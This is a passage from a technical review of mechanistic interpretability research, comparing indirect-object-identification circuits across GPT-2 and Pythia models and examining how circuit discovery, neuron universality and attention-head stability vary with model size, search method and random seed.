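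| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9 and two weaker ones | 4.6, 4.11, 5.0 |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 6.6, 7.2, 7.9 |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 8.2, 8.10, 9.4, 10.7 |
| Copy suppression that helps | None | 8.9 |
| Heads that work against the right answer | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.1, 9.5 |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads | None listed |

The main stages come in the same order and at similar depths in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and S-inhibition heads steer the name movers in both. The two models differ in training data, tokenizer, position encoding and the use of dropout. Their agreement is therefore better evidence for the universality hypothesis than agreement between two Pythia models, which share all four.

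The most obvious difference is that Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads and detects the repeated name with induction heads alone, while the larger Pythia models use both. The models therefore share an algorithm but don't all use the same types of heads to carry it out. Rotary position encoding cannot explain the difference, since every Pythia model uses it. The cause could be model size or chance in one training run, and the only way to tell is to examine 160M models trained with other seeds.

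The S-inhibition heads in Pythia provide both token and position information, as they do in GPT-2 small. Pythia therefore constructs a position signal despite its rotary encoding, but Tigges and colleagues do not examine how.

### Copy suppression and self-repair

Copy suppression heads work against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but Tigges and colleagues found that they help the Pythia IOI circuit. By the time these heads act, both names already have high logits. The heads lower the logit of the name that occurs more often in the prompt, which is the wrong answer.

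However, Tigges and colleagues' diagram for Pythia-160M lists one copy suppression head that helps (head 8.9) and another that hurts (head 9.5). They do not report how strongly such heads help or hurt at each model size, so the difference from GPT-2 small may be more a shift in the balance between helpful and harmful heads than a complete reversal of their effect.

The helpful kind closely resembles head 19.1, which Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium. In Pythia, too, the name movers use the output of the S-inhibition heads, but the heads that suppress the repeated name do not. In this respect, GPT-2 medium is more like Pythia-160M than like GPT-2 small, even though the two GPT-2 models belong to the same family. Evidently, two models in the same family don't always share every part of a circuit, and some parts recur in another family.

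Pythia-160M also has a form of self-repair. When Tigges and colleagues disabled the name movers, the heads that normally oppose the right answer opposed it less. EleutherAI trained Pythia without dropout, so a model can develop at least this kind of compensation without it. Backup name movers compensate differently, by taking over the copying, so this result doesn't show whether they need dropout.

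### Scoring the three steps at four sizes

To check whether the algorithm stays the same, Tigges and colleagues scored each of its three steps. The score is the effect of the heads with a recognised role divided by the effect of all heads that act on the same target. They used absolute values, so heads that help and heads that hurt both count.

| Target | Recognised roles | How a head qualifies | Score |
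|---|---|---|---|
| The output | Name movers, negative name movers, copy suppression heads | More than 10% on the test for its role | Above 70% |
| The name movers | S-inhibition heads | Passes a three-part causal test | Generally above 50% |
| The S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate-token heads | Above-average score, then manual inspection | Generally above 50% |

The causal test for S-inhibition heads removes the position signal but keeps the token signal. A head qualifies only if the removal lowers the logit difference through the name movers, reduces their attention to the correct name, and increases their attention to the repeated name.

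Tigges and colleagues computed these scores for the 160M, 410M, 1.4B and 2.8B models. They left out the 70M model because it does not learn the task. They tested every checkpoint after the circuit had formed for the 160M model, and tested about a third of those checkpoints for the larger models. The scores stayed fairly level, even when individual heads lost or gained a role.

The second step is especially informative because it belongs to the distinctive part of the IOI circuit, which Merullo and colleagues did not trace in GPT-2 Large or XL. In Pythia, this step recurs in four models, the largest of which has almost 18 times as many parameters as the smallest. For this task, the models therefore share most head roles and at least some connections, which is more than the shared general principles that weak universality requires.

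### Whether the search favours familiar roles

Earlier research, much of it on GPT-2 small, defined these roles. Researchers who look for name movers and S-inhibition heads in a new model may fit its heads into those categories and overlook an unfamiliar mechanism. High scores would then partly reflect the choice of categories.

The procedure partly protects against this. Tigges and colleagues measured the effect of every head before deciding which ones had a recognised role. They kept the unrecognised heads in the denominator, so the scores would have been low if most of the effect had come from those heads. The S-inhibition test is also demanding, because a head must change the name movers' attention in the predicted direction.

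The tests for the other roles are much easier to pass. Wang and colleagues found that an average head in GPT-2 small has a copy score below 20%, so a 10% cut-off could admit heads that copy no better than average.

The test for copy suppression has a similar problem. It removes everything a head does except copy suppression and measures, on ordinary text, how much of the head's effect on the model's predictions remains. A head that scores just over 10% could owe almost 90% of its effect to something else. For induction and duplicate-token heads, some heads in every model will score above average whether or not they perform the role. Identifying these heads therefore depends mostly on manual inspection, which relies on the judgement of researchers who already know the GPT-2 circuit.

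Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but argue that applying them consistently still allows checkpoints to be compared. This is reasonable for showing that a model's circuit is stable over time. But a threshold that includes the wrong heads can do so at every checkpoint and every model size, and applying it consistently does not correct the error.

The scores also combine roles, which hides known differences between models. The first score does not distinguish copying the right name from suppressing the wrong one, so a model that relied on copying could score the same as one that relied on suppression. The third score is the same whether a model detects the repetition with induction heads, duplicate-token heads or both. It can therefore stay high in Pythia-160M and in the larger models even though they differ in which of these heads they use.

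The recognised heads leave up to 30% of the effect unexplained at the output and roughly half at each of the two earlier steps. If all three scores were at these minimums and the shares simply multiplied, the recognised heads would account for only about 18% of the effect through the whole chain (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5). Absolute effects do not combine this neatly, and the true figure is probably higher because most scores are above the minimum. But the scores do not rule out a substantial second mechanism, which could differ between model sizes. The MLPs add to this uncertainty because the scores compare heads only with other heads.

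### An independent check of the labels

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) reexamined the published roles of heads in Pythia-160M while testing an AI agent that designs its own experiments to explain what each head in a circuit does. The agent disagreed with the label "previous-token head" for head 2.6, so the researchers checked it on 150 passages from the Pile. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head may still attend to the previous token when the circuit relies on it, but the label does not describe the head's general behaviour well.

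Haklay and colleagues also tested whether heads with the same label are interchangeable. They swapped the weights that determine where two heads attend and, separately, the weights that determine what the heads write. After each swap, they measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the two heads do the same job, the change should be small.

A score from −1 to 1 summarises the results. It is higher when heads are easier to swap within their group than with heads from other groups. The published groups for Pythia-160M scored 0.10, compared with an average of −0.24 for random groups. For GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21 and random ones −0.28.

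The labels for Pythia-160M therefore capture real similarities between heads, and Tigges and colleagues probably didn't just impose the GPT-2 categories on unrelated components. But 0.10 is a low score, so the groups are not sharply separated. Part of the difference from GPT-2 small's score may arise because four of the seven groups in Pythia-160M contain a single head, and the usual formula gives such a head a score of zero.

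Haklay and colleagues used IOI step scores to check only the smallest of the four Pythia models. Nobody has published the same test for the 410M, 1.4B and 2.8B circuits, so their role labels are still based on the original criteria.

### One algorithm in one family

Tigges and colleagues measured the consistency of an algorithm only for IOI, although the title of their Pythia paper refers to circuit analyses in general. For greater-than, they showed when induction and successor heads develop but did not score the steps that connect these heads to the answer. In GPT-2, late MLPs do most of the comparison between years, so two Pythia models could have the same heads and still compare the years differently.

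The results for gendered pronouns and subject-verb agreement are even less specific. Tigges and colleagues describe both tasks as dominated by MLPs. They report performance, circuit size and the turnover of nodes during training, but not what the individual components do, so models of two different sizes could match on all three measures and still use different algorithms.

Tigges and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their results are limited to Pythia, whose models share an architecture and training setup. The comparison shows that a much larger model can use the same IOI algorithm as a smaller one when almost everything else stays the same. It does not show whether the algorithm depends on the Pile, the order of the data or the architecture, because none of these varied. The match with GPT-2 small makes it less likely that the algorithm depends on Pythia's data or position encoding,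 but that comparison covers only one task, and both models are transformers trained on mostly English text.

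## Different subgraphs that do the same job in one Pythia model

Tigges and colleagues ran one circuit search per task at each checkpoint, so differences between the circuits of two Pythia sizes could come from the models or from the search. Repeating the search within one model helps separate these causes because the weights stay the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in five sizes of Pythia and found that two circuits for the same task can share fewer than half their edges and still perform about equally well.

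### Copying words of different frequency

The task is literal sequence copying. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. In a shortened example, "river lamp stone cloud ... river lamp stone" should continue with "cloud". Because the words are random, the model has to find the answer by matching the repeated sequence, as induction heads do.

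Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words by how often they occur in the Pile and formed four bands of 703 words each, from very high to low frequency. In four conditions, each prompt used words from a single band. A fifth, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. Rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, so the researchers used only lowercase words and matched the bands for word length. The rule for finding the answer was the same in all five conditions.

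They found the circuits with ACDC, an automated search that starts from the whole model and tests one edge at a time by replacing the activation it carries with the one from an altered prompt. If this changes the model's output by less than a set threshold, the search permanently removes the edge. The altered prompts had random words in place of the five repeated words, so there was nothing to copy.

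They ran the search three times per condition in each of the 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B and 1.4B models, using new words each time, which produced 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, and removing only the circuit's edges reduced accuracy to almost zero. The 70M model is a weak test case because it copies correctly only 30 to 67% of the time.

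### Different edges, similar accuracy

The table shows the average overlap between circuits (Jaccard similarity of their edges), as well as the circuits' accuracy on the words used to find them and on words from other conditions.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
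| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Most of the structural difference appears even when the band stays the same. Changing the band lowers the overlap by only 0.013 to 0.032, although this drop is statistically reliable in every model. In the 1.4B model, 21 to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three searches. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on the words from another search in the same band, accuracy averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of its level on the original words.

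An overlap of 0.385 is low but far above chance. The circuits in the 1.4B model contain about 2.8% of its edges, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.014.

In the 1.4B model, circuits transferred better from low-frequency bands to high-frequency bands than in the other direction. Circuits from the two lower bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two higher ones, while circuits from the higher bands reached only 71.7% on the lower ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the low-frequency circuits, which are slightly larger and include most of the edges in the high-frequency ones.

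Repeating the main analysis on subject-verb agreement again showed that circuits with different edges transferred well. But the low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger, and the transfer asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models. The asymmetry therefore seems to be specific to the copying task.

### The edges that most circuits share

To look for a common core, Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how many of the five conditions each edge appeared in. Edges found in all five kept 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the 70M model, but only 14% in the 1.4B model. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model larger than 70M.

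They attribute the gap between these two cores to redundancy. If a larger model has several routes that do the same job, the search can remove any one of them with little effect, and small differences in the prompts determine which route remains. The strict core then loses edges that matter, because different searches keep different versions of the same step. Previous-token heads are especially common in the strict core, as are induction heads in the three largest models, so it contains the known copying mechanism.

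Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that edges specific to one band help on all bands. In the 1.4B model, adding such edges to the strict core raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 points on the other bands. However, in all five models the gain on the edges' own band matches the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. This suggests that the added edges include all the circuit's edges outside the strict core, even those that several bands share. If so, the test provides little evidence about edges unique to one band. The finding that whole circuits transfer doesn't depend on this test.

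In another experiment, the researchers bypassed the circuits and replaced the full model's internal state at the last token with its state from a prompt in another band. In models above 70M, the output followed the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and whether the bands matched made almost no difference. These swaps worked best in the last quarter of the layers, where the state may already contain the answer. They show that late layers handle rare and common words interchangeably, but they don't show that earlier layers find the answer in the same way for both.

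### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

How different two circuits look also depends on what researchers leave intact when they test them. Suppose a search keeps one edge from an induction head to a later head and removes the induction head's other outgoing edges. In edge-level evaluation, only the kept edge carries the normal activation, while in source-level evaluation all of the head's outgoing edges carry it, including those the search removed.

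Source-level evaluation inflated the strict core's accuracy by 85 percentage points in the 1.4B model, from about 12% at edge level to 97%, and by 22 points in the 70M model. A core that lacks most of the necessary connections can therefore appear nearly complete when evaluated at source level. The inflation must be much smaller for the complete circuits in models above 70M, since they already score 88 to 96% at edge level.

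The 87% faithfulness of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is closer to a source-level figure, because Wang and colleagues kept or corrupted whole heads. It shows that those heads can do most of the task, but not that the published connections between them are sufficient. Path patching provides separate evidence for the connections.

### A control with two different rules

High transfer is informative only if the tests can detect a real difference. To check whether they can, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicates which rule applies. Under the copying rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and output the token that followed it. Under the lookup rule, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised during training.

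Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not lookup, while disabling the MLPs in the same layers impaired lookup but not copying. This showed, before the circuit search began, that the two rules used different components.

In these six models, the method distinguished between the rules. Circuits found for the same rule transferred almost perfectly between searches, with an overlap of 0.789. Across rules, overlap fell to 0.211 and accuracy in choosing between the two rules' answers fell to 57.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Components specific to one rule did not help with the other.

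Transfer could therefore have been low, which makes the high transfer between frequency bands informative. The control also shows why no fixed overlap value can separate circuits that do the same job from circuits that do different jobs. Two circuits for the same band in Pythia-1.4B have an overlap of 0.385, which is closer to the overlap for different rules in the small transformers than to the overlap for the same rule.

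### What these tests could miss

The control is a relatively easy case, because one rule depends on attention heads and the other on MLPs. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether their method would detect mechanisms that compete naturally in a pretrained model. It also doesn't test whether ACDC recovers a known set of edges.

ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions together. If two bands used the same edge at different positions, a transferred circuit would keep it at both, making transfer look better than it is. The experiments cover one model family, two simple tasks and one kind of input variation. For models with at least a billion parameters, the researchers recommend at least five searches per condition instead of the three their resources allowed.

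A small advantage for a circuit's own band remains, between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points in the copying task. It disappears when the researchers set removed activations to zero instead of taking them from an altered prompt. But zeroing also brings the models from 410M upward close to chance, so this test cannot rule out weak specialisation in those models.

It is also unclear how much of the variation in edges reflects the model itself. The search is unstable and several small subgraphs can pass the same test, but this doesn't prove that the full model runs several independent pathways for copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that researchers would have to disable several circuits together to find out whether it does.

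### Many explanations of one small network

In a small enough network, researchers can check every possible circuit instead of relying on a search. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

A search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in an average of about 536 consistent ways. A second search started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could implement their steps. Across the two algorithms, 159 such assignments passed a causal test perfectly.

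The XOR network poses a deeper problem than Pythia, where different edges seem to carry out one copying mechanism. Even a single circuit in the XOR network is compatible with different algorithms, so knowing the exact subgraph isn't enough to determine how the network computes its answer.

When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger but also learn many more tasks, so it's hard to extrapolate from these trends. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not apply to large language models, but argue that anyone who believes this should show why it would disappear.

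There is evidence of at least part of the problem in GPT-2. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two subgraphs for IOI that each chose the right name 100% of the time with every other edge set to zero. One has 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, but they share only 96, an overlap of 4.1%.

Chen and colleagues obtained this low figure by penalising overlap during the search, so it shows how different two working subgraphs can be rather than how different they usually are. An optimiser that can choose among tens of thousands of edges may also assemble a solution that the intact model doesn't use. When the researchers removed one subgraph, accuracy fell to about chance even though over 90% of the other's edges remained, so the second subgraph doesn't simply take over when the first is missing.

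In Pythia, low structural overlap between two circuits often arises because the search happened to keep different edges when several would have worked, so it does not show that the circuits use different mechanisms.

### When circuits for one task fail to transfer

Some structural differences do matter. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two. They searched for a circuit on each variant and tested it on the others, using GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

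Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for seven. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants showed transfer in both directions. A one-way failure may only mean that a harder variant needs additional components, so the best evidence for different mechanisms is the seven of 136 pairs with no transfer in either direction. Those seven pairs also suggest that transfer tests can detect differences in pretrained models, which the artificial control could not establish.

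Overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. The first two groups were indistinguishable by overlap alone, and the third would have been hard to identify.

Rai and colleagues also found that a faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they searched for one circuit on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. A circuit found using only addition problems scored −0.17 on the box questions, worse than no circuit at all. A high score for a single circuit therefore doesn't mean the model handles every example the same way.

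### High overlap between unrelated tasks

High overlap can also be misleading, because some components are needed for almost everything a model does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLPs with the highest estimated effect. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of that task's examples.

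Circuits found with EAP-IG, the method that Tigges and colleagues used, had an average overlap of 0.56 between two different tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. With a different search method, relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. When Li and Subramani applied both methods to the same task, the two circuits had an overlap of 0.23, so by this measure changing the search method makes a bigger difference than changing the task.

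In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads. One of these heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to relevant words whatever the task. Li and Subramani did not analyse what the MLPs do.

Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more task-specific. Disabling a task's own neurons lowered performance by 27 to 29 points more than disabling another task's neurons. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Smaller units therefore distinguish tasks better but give a less stable description of any one task. Li and Subramani did not test models above 4 billion parameters or tasks with several steps, so the trade-off may differ for those.

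Li and Subramani apply their criticism to the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found between IOI and Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium, since shared heads need not mean a shared algorithm. The criticism is only partly convincing here. The 78% figure is for attention heads, while much of the overlap between Li and Subramani's circuits comes from MLPs. Merullo and colleagues also found much less sharing between IOI and two less similar tasks. Their intervention on Colored Objects provides evidence for a common mechanism, and that evidence doesn't depend on the percentage.

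An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much circuits overlap across repeated searches for one task, and how much they overlap across unrelated tasks. Both baselines should use the same model and search method. Transfer tests between two sizes of Pythia are no easier than measuring overlap, because researchers cannot simply run one model's circuit inside the other. They have to compare what the components do, as Tigges and colleagues did for IOI.

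## The same model trained again from another random seed

If each size is trained only once, a difference between two Pythia models could come from size or from chance. Retraining one model with a different seed separates the two causes, because size, data, tokenizer and architecture stay the same.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, assume that a new seed is the smallest change anyone can make to a model. If so, the agreement between models that differ only in seed is a rough upper limit on the agreement to expect between models that differ in size or data.

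Two runs of GPT-2 small from different seeds each have 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, but the order of heads and neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Researchers still have to define what counts as a counterpart before they can compare the runs' components.

Much of the evidence comes from the same few models. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models trained GPT-2 small five times on OpenWebText, using the same recipe and a different seed each time, and did the same for GPT-2 medium. These models have OpenAI's architecture, except for a change in how they scale attention scores, but were not trained on OpenAI's data.

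### Neurons that respond to the same text

Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation of every neuron on 100 million tokens from the Pile. They then scored each neuron in one run by how well it matched neurons in the others:

1. Correlate its activations with those of every neuron in another run, and keep the highest correlation.
2. Replace the other run's neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer, and again keep the highest correlation. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate by luck, and this step estimates how strongly.
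3. Subtract the second figure from the first, and average the result over the four other runs.

In symbols, the excess correlation of neuron i is

excess(i) = average over runs m of [maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ′(i, j)]

where ρ(i, j) is the correlation with neuron j of run m and ρ′(i, j) is the correlation with random mixture j.

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. By this standard, 4.16% of neurons are universal in GPT-2 small, 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. They acknowledge that there is no principled threshold. Still, the great majority of neurons have no close counterpart, even under conditions they chose to favour agreement.

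A neuron that has a close match in one other run usually has one in all of them. For universal neurons, the highest and lowest of the four correlations differ by only 0.105 on average. Matching neurons also tend to be at similar depths.

Universal neurons are usually easy to interpret, and many respond to simple properties of the text. The most common kind fires on a particular word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that fires on the letter itself and, less strongly, on words that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to a comma in the previous token, to a position in the text, or to places in Japan.

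The runs could have learned the same features despite the low percentages, because a network can spread one feature over many neurons, and two runs can spread it differently. Gurnee and colleagues take their result as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" also considers whether larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons, since GPT-2 medium's share is less than a third of GPT-2 small's. Size alone cannot explain the figures, because Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small but has about the same share as GPT-2 medium. The paper leaves the question open until someone trains larger models from several seeds.

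The runs agree more closely in how their neurons affect the output. From about the middle layer of GPT-2 medium onward, more and more neurons raise the logits of a group of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. In the last few layers, neurons that lower the logits of such a group become much more common. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all five runs of GPT-2 medium, and a largely similar one in five Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Models that differ in seed, size or family can therefore share a general principle even though few of their individual neurons match, as weak universality predicts.

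### When universal neurons appear

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed the five Stanford runs of GPT-2 small during training. They used 5 million tokens and tested three thresholds for the excess correlation. The table gives the share of neurons above each threshold.

| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
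| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

A quarter of the way through the 400,000-step training run, the share at the 0.5 threshold was already 83% of its level at three quarters. Universal neurons therefore form early, but the first checkpoint comes too late to show exactly when. The threshold affects the share much more than the stage of training does, since lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share by almost five. The percentages are not directly comparable with Gurnee's 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of runs separately instead of averaging over four pairs.

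More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the layers just before the middle.

Nandan and colleagues also set the output of these neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially, with the largest effect in the first layer. They report that doing the same to all the other neurons hardly changed the predictions. If that is right, GPT-2 small could lose about 95% of its MLP neurons with little damage, which would be very surprising. They do not clearly describe how they chose the neurons for this control, so the result needs an independent check before anyone concludes that the model's predictions depend mostly on the shared neurons.

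### Attention heads in 50 training runs

Circuits such as the one for IOI consist mainly of attention heads, so the stability of heads matters more here than that of neurons. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 24 small transformers 50 times each and two versions of GPT-2 small five times each, for a total of 1,210 runs. The small models have 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, and half of them have no MLPs. Each of these small designs comes in two versions, trained with different optimizers (the rules that update the weights during training).

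To compare heads, Bali and colleagues used attention patterns, which are the weights a head gives to each earlier token from each position in a prompt. The tokens are the same for every run, so two patterns are comparable without any alignment of the models' internal vectors. For a head h in a chosen reference run, the method has three steps:

1. On each of 100 prompts, compute the cosine similarity between the pattern of h and that of each head j in the same layer of another run. Average over the prompts to get s(h, j).
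2. Keep the highest value, which belongs to the best match for h in that run.
3. Average these best values over all the other runs.

With N runs in total, the stability of head h is

S(h) = 1/(N − 1) × Σₙ maxⱼ s(h, j)

where n runs over the other training runs and j over the heads in the same layer of run n. A score of 1 means that every other run has a head with an identical pattern.

Heads were least stable in the middle of the network. In the 8-layer and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. In one model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, the average stability score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again in the last layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Scores fell as prompts became longer.

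The induction heads and S-inhibition heads are the most distinctive part of the IOI circuit, and in GPT-2 small they are in the range where heads generally vary most between seeds.

Allowing a head to match a head in any layer of another run raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, though the best match for a middle-layer head was often in a neighbouring layer. A given attention pattern therefore appears at a fairly similar depth across runs of the same model.

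### Where a head attends and what it writes

Bali and colleagues also compared the heads within each layer of a single run and found that heads in the middle layers differ more from one another than those in early and late layers. If all the heads in a layer are similar, each will have a good match in another run, even if that run lacks its counterpart. Part of the dip in the middle layers may therefore come from how distinctive their heads are, rather than from how unreliably they form.

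The cosine similarity scores can also be high for unrelated heads, because attention weights are never negative and, as Gurnee and colleagues note, heads frequently put all their attention on the first token. Gurnee's team subtracted a chance level from their neuron scores, but Bali and colleagues do not, so a score of 0.70 could represent a much weaker match than it seems.

Even identical attention patterns would not establish that two heads do the same job. An attention pattern shows which positions a head reads from, but other weights determine what the head writes. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.0 and 10.7 both attend to the name that is not repeated, but 10.0 raises that name's logit and 10.7 lowers it. Comparing attention patterns on IOI prompts could wrongly match two such heads from different runs.

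A low score is equally ambiguous, because two runs can divide the same work among their heads in different ways. Bali and colleagues warn that a circuit found in only one training run could be due to chance. Their results justify the warning, but they did not look for any particular circuit in their runs, so the results do not show that any published circuit fails to recur.

They tested whether unstable heads matter by disabling heads one at a time and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. Unstable heads seemed more important in later layers. But this is weak evidence, because the correlations within layers were small and noisy, and a layer has at most 16 heads.

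### Weight decay and the residual stream

The training recipe also affects how much models trained from different seeds agree. Bali and colleagues noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, so they trained a second version of each model using AdamW instead of Adam. AdamW applies weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

Stability rose clearly in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, but only a little in the 2-layer and 4-layer models with MLPs. The models' ability to predict text hardly changed. The comparison is cleanest for the small models, where both versions had the same learning rate. For GPT-2 small, the AdamW runs also had twice the learning rate of the Adam runs, so weight decay may not be the only cause.

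Two laboratories could train equally good models and find different amounts of agreement between seeds. The Stanford models used weight decay, so models trained without it may agree less between seeds.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads. Bali and colleagues measured its stability with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models by which inputs each represents as similar. They scored the heads on a different scale, so the size of the gap has no clear meaning.

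CKA also ignores rotations. Suppose two runs represent the same features, but the whole space is rotated in the second run. CKA would give these runs a perfect score, while a search for matching neurons could find almost nothing. Gurnee and colleagues mention earlier work, mostly on image models, that supports the idea that runs can share features without sharing neurons. In one case, networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but with different basis vectors.

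A rotation could explain why residual streams agree across runs while most neurons do not, but it cannot fully explain the MLPs. If each MLP layer were an arbitrary rotation of its counterpart in another run, real neurons would match no better than random mixtures of neurons. In fact, 1 to 5% of them match much better. A rotation would matter little for circuits, since the same features could still connect in the same ways. But a high CKA score does not identify any feature, so it cannot show that the two runs contain the same ones.

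### Indirect object identification in five retrained models

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-2 small and the five Stanford versions on the IOI task. Only comparisons among the five Stanford models isolate the effect of the seed, because OpenAI's model also differs in training data and attention scaling.

They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name. In the base prompt, John gives the drink and the answer is "Mary". In the donor prompt, Mary gives the drink and the answer is "John". They ran the base prompt but replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token with those from the donor prompt. The intervention succeeds if the model now prefers "John", which means those heads carry enough information to change the answer.

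For each model, they selected the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts, which took about 33.6 million interventions per model. To avoid missing a small set outside the 14, they also tested each of the model's 144 heads alone and all 10,296 pairs of heads.

The table gives the success rate of the best set of each size, and the smallest set that succeeds more than 90% of the time.

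| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
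| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

The result for OpenAI's model fits the published circuit, in which all three heads are S-inhibition heads. These heads steer the name movers away from one of the names. If they carry the donor's signal, the name movers should copy "John" rather than "Mary". He and colleagues did not use path patching, but they arrived at the same heads as Wang and colleagues.

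The five retrained models resemble one another closely. Each has exactly one pair of heads that passes 90%, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. Head 8.7 appears in two of the pairs, but head indices are arbitrary, so this is not evidence that the two heads correspond.

The best pair in OpenAI's model succeeds only 46.6% of the time, compared with 90.5% to 97.5% for the retrained models. Chance in a single run could produce such an outlier, but the difference in training data or attention scaling is a more likely cause. A small change in recipe may therefore alter this part of the circuit more than a new seed does, which is a reason for caution about extending results from a single family to others.

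He and colleagues did not investigate what the heads in the retrained models do. In OpenAI's model, layer 8 contains S-inhibition heads and layers 9 and 10 contain name movers, so each pair could be an S-inhibition head and a name mover. The later head could instead suppress the repeated name directly, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium. These would be different circuits, and the success rates alone do not show which one a retrained model has.

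The intervention also covers only the last token. Duplicate-token and induction heads act at the second mention of "John", so the experiment cannot detect them. The sets in the table are the smallest groups of heads that can switch the answer when changed at the last token, not complete circuits like the 26 heads Wang and colleagues described.

### Why the number of heads can mislead

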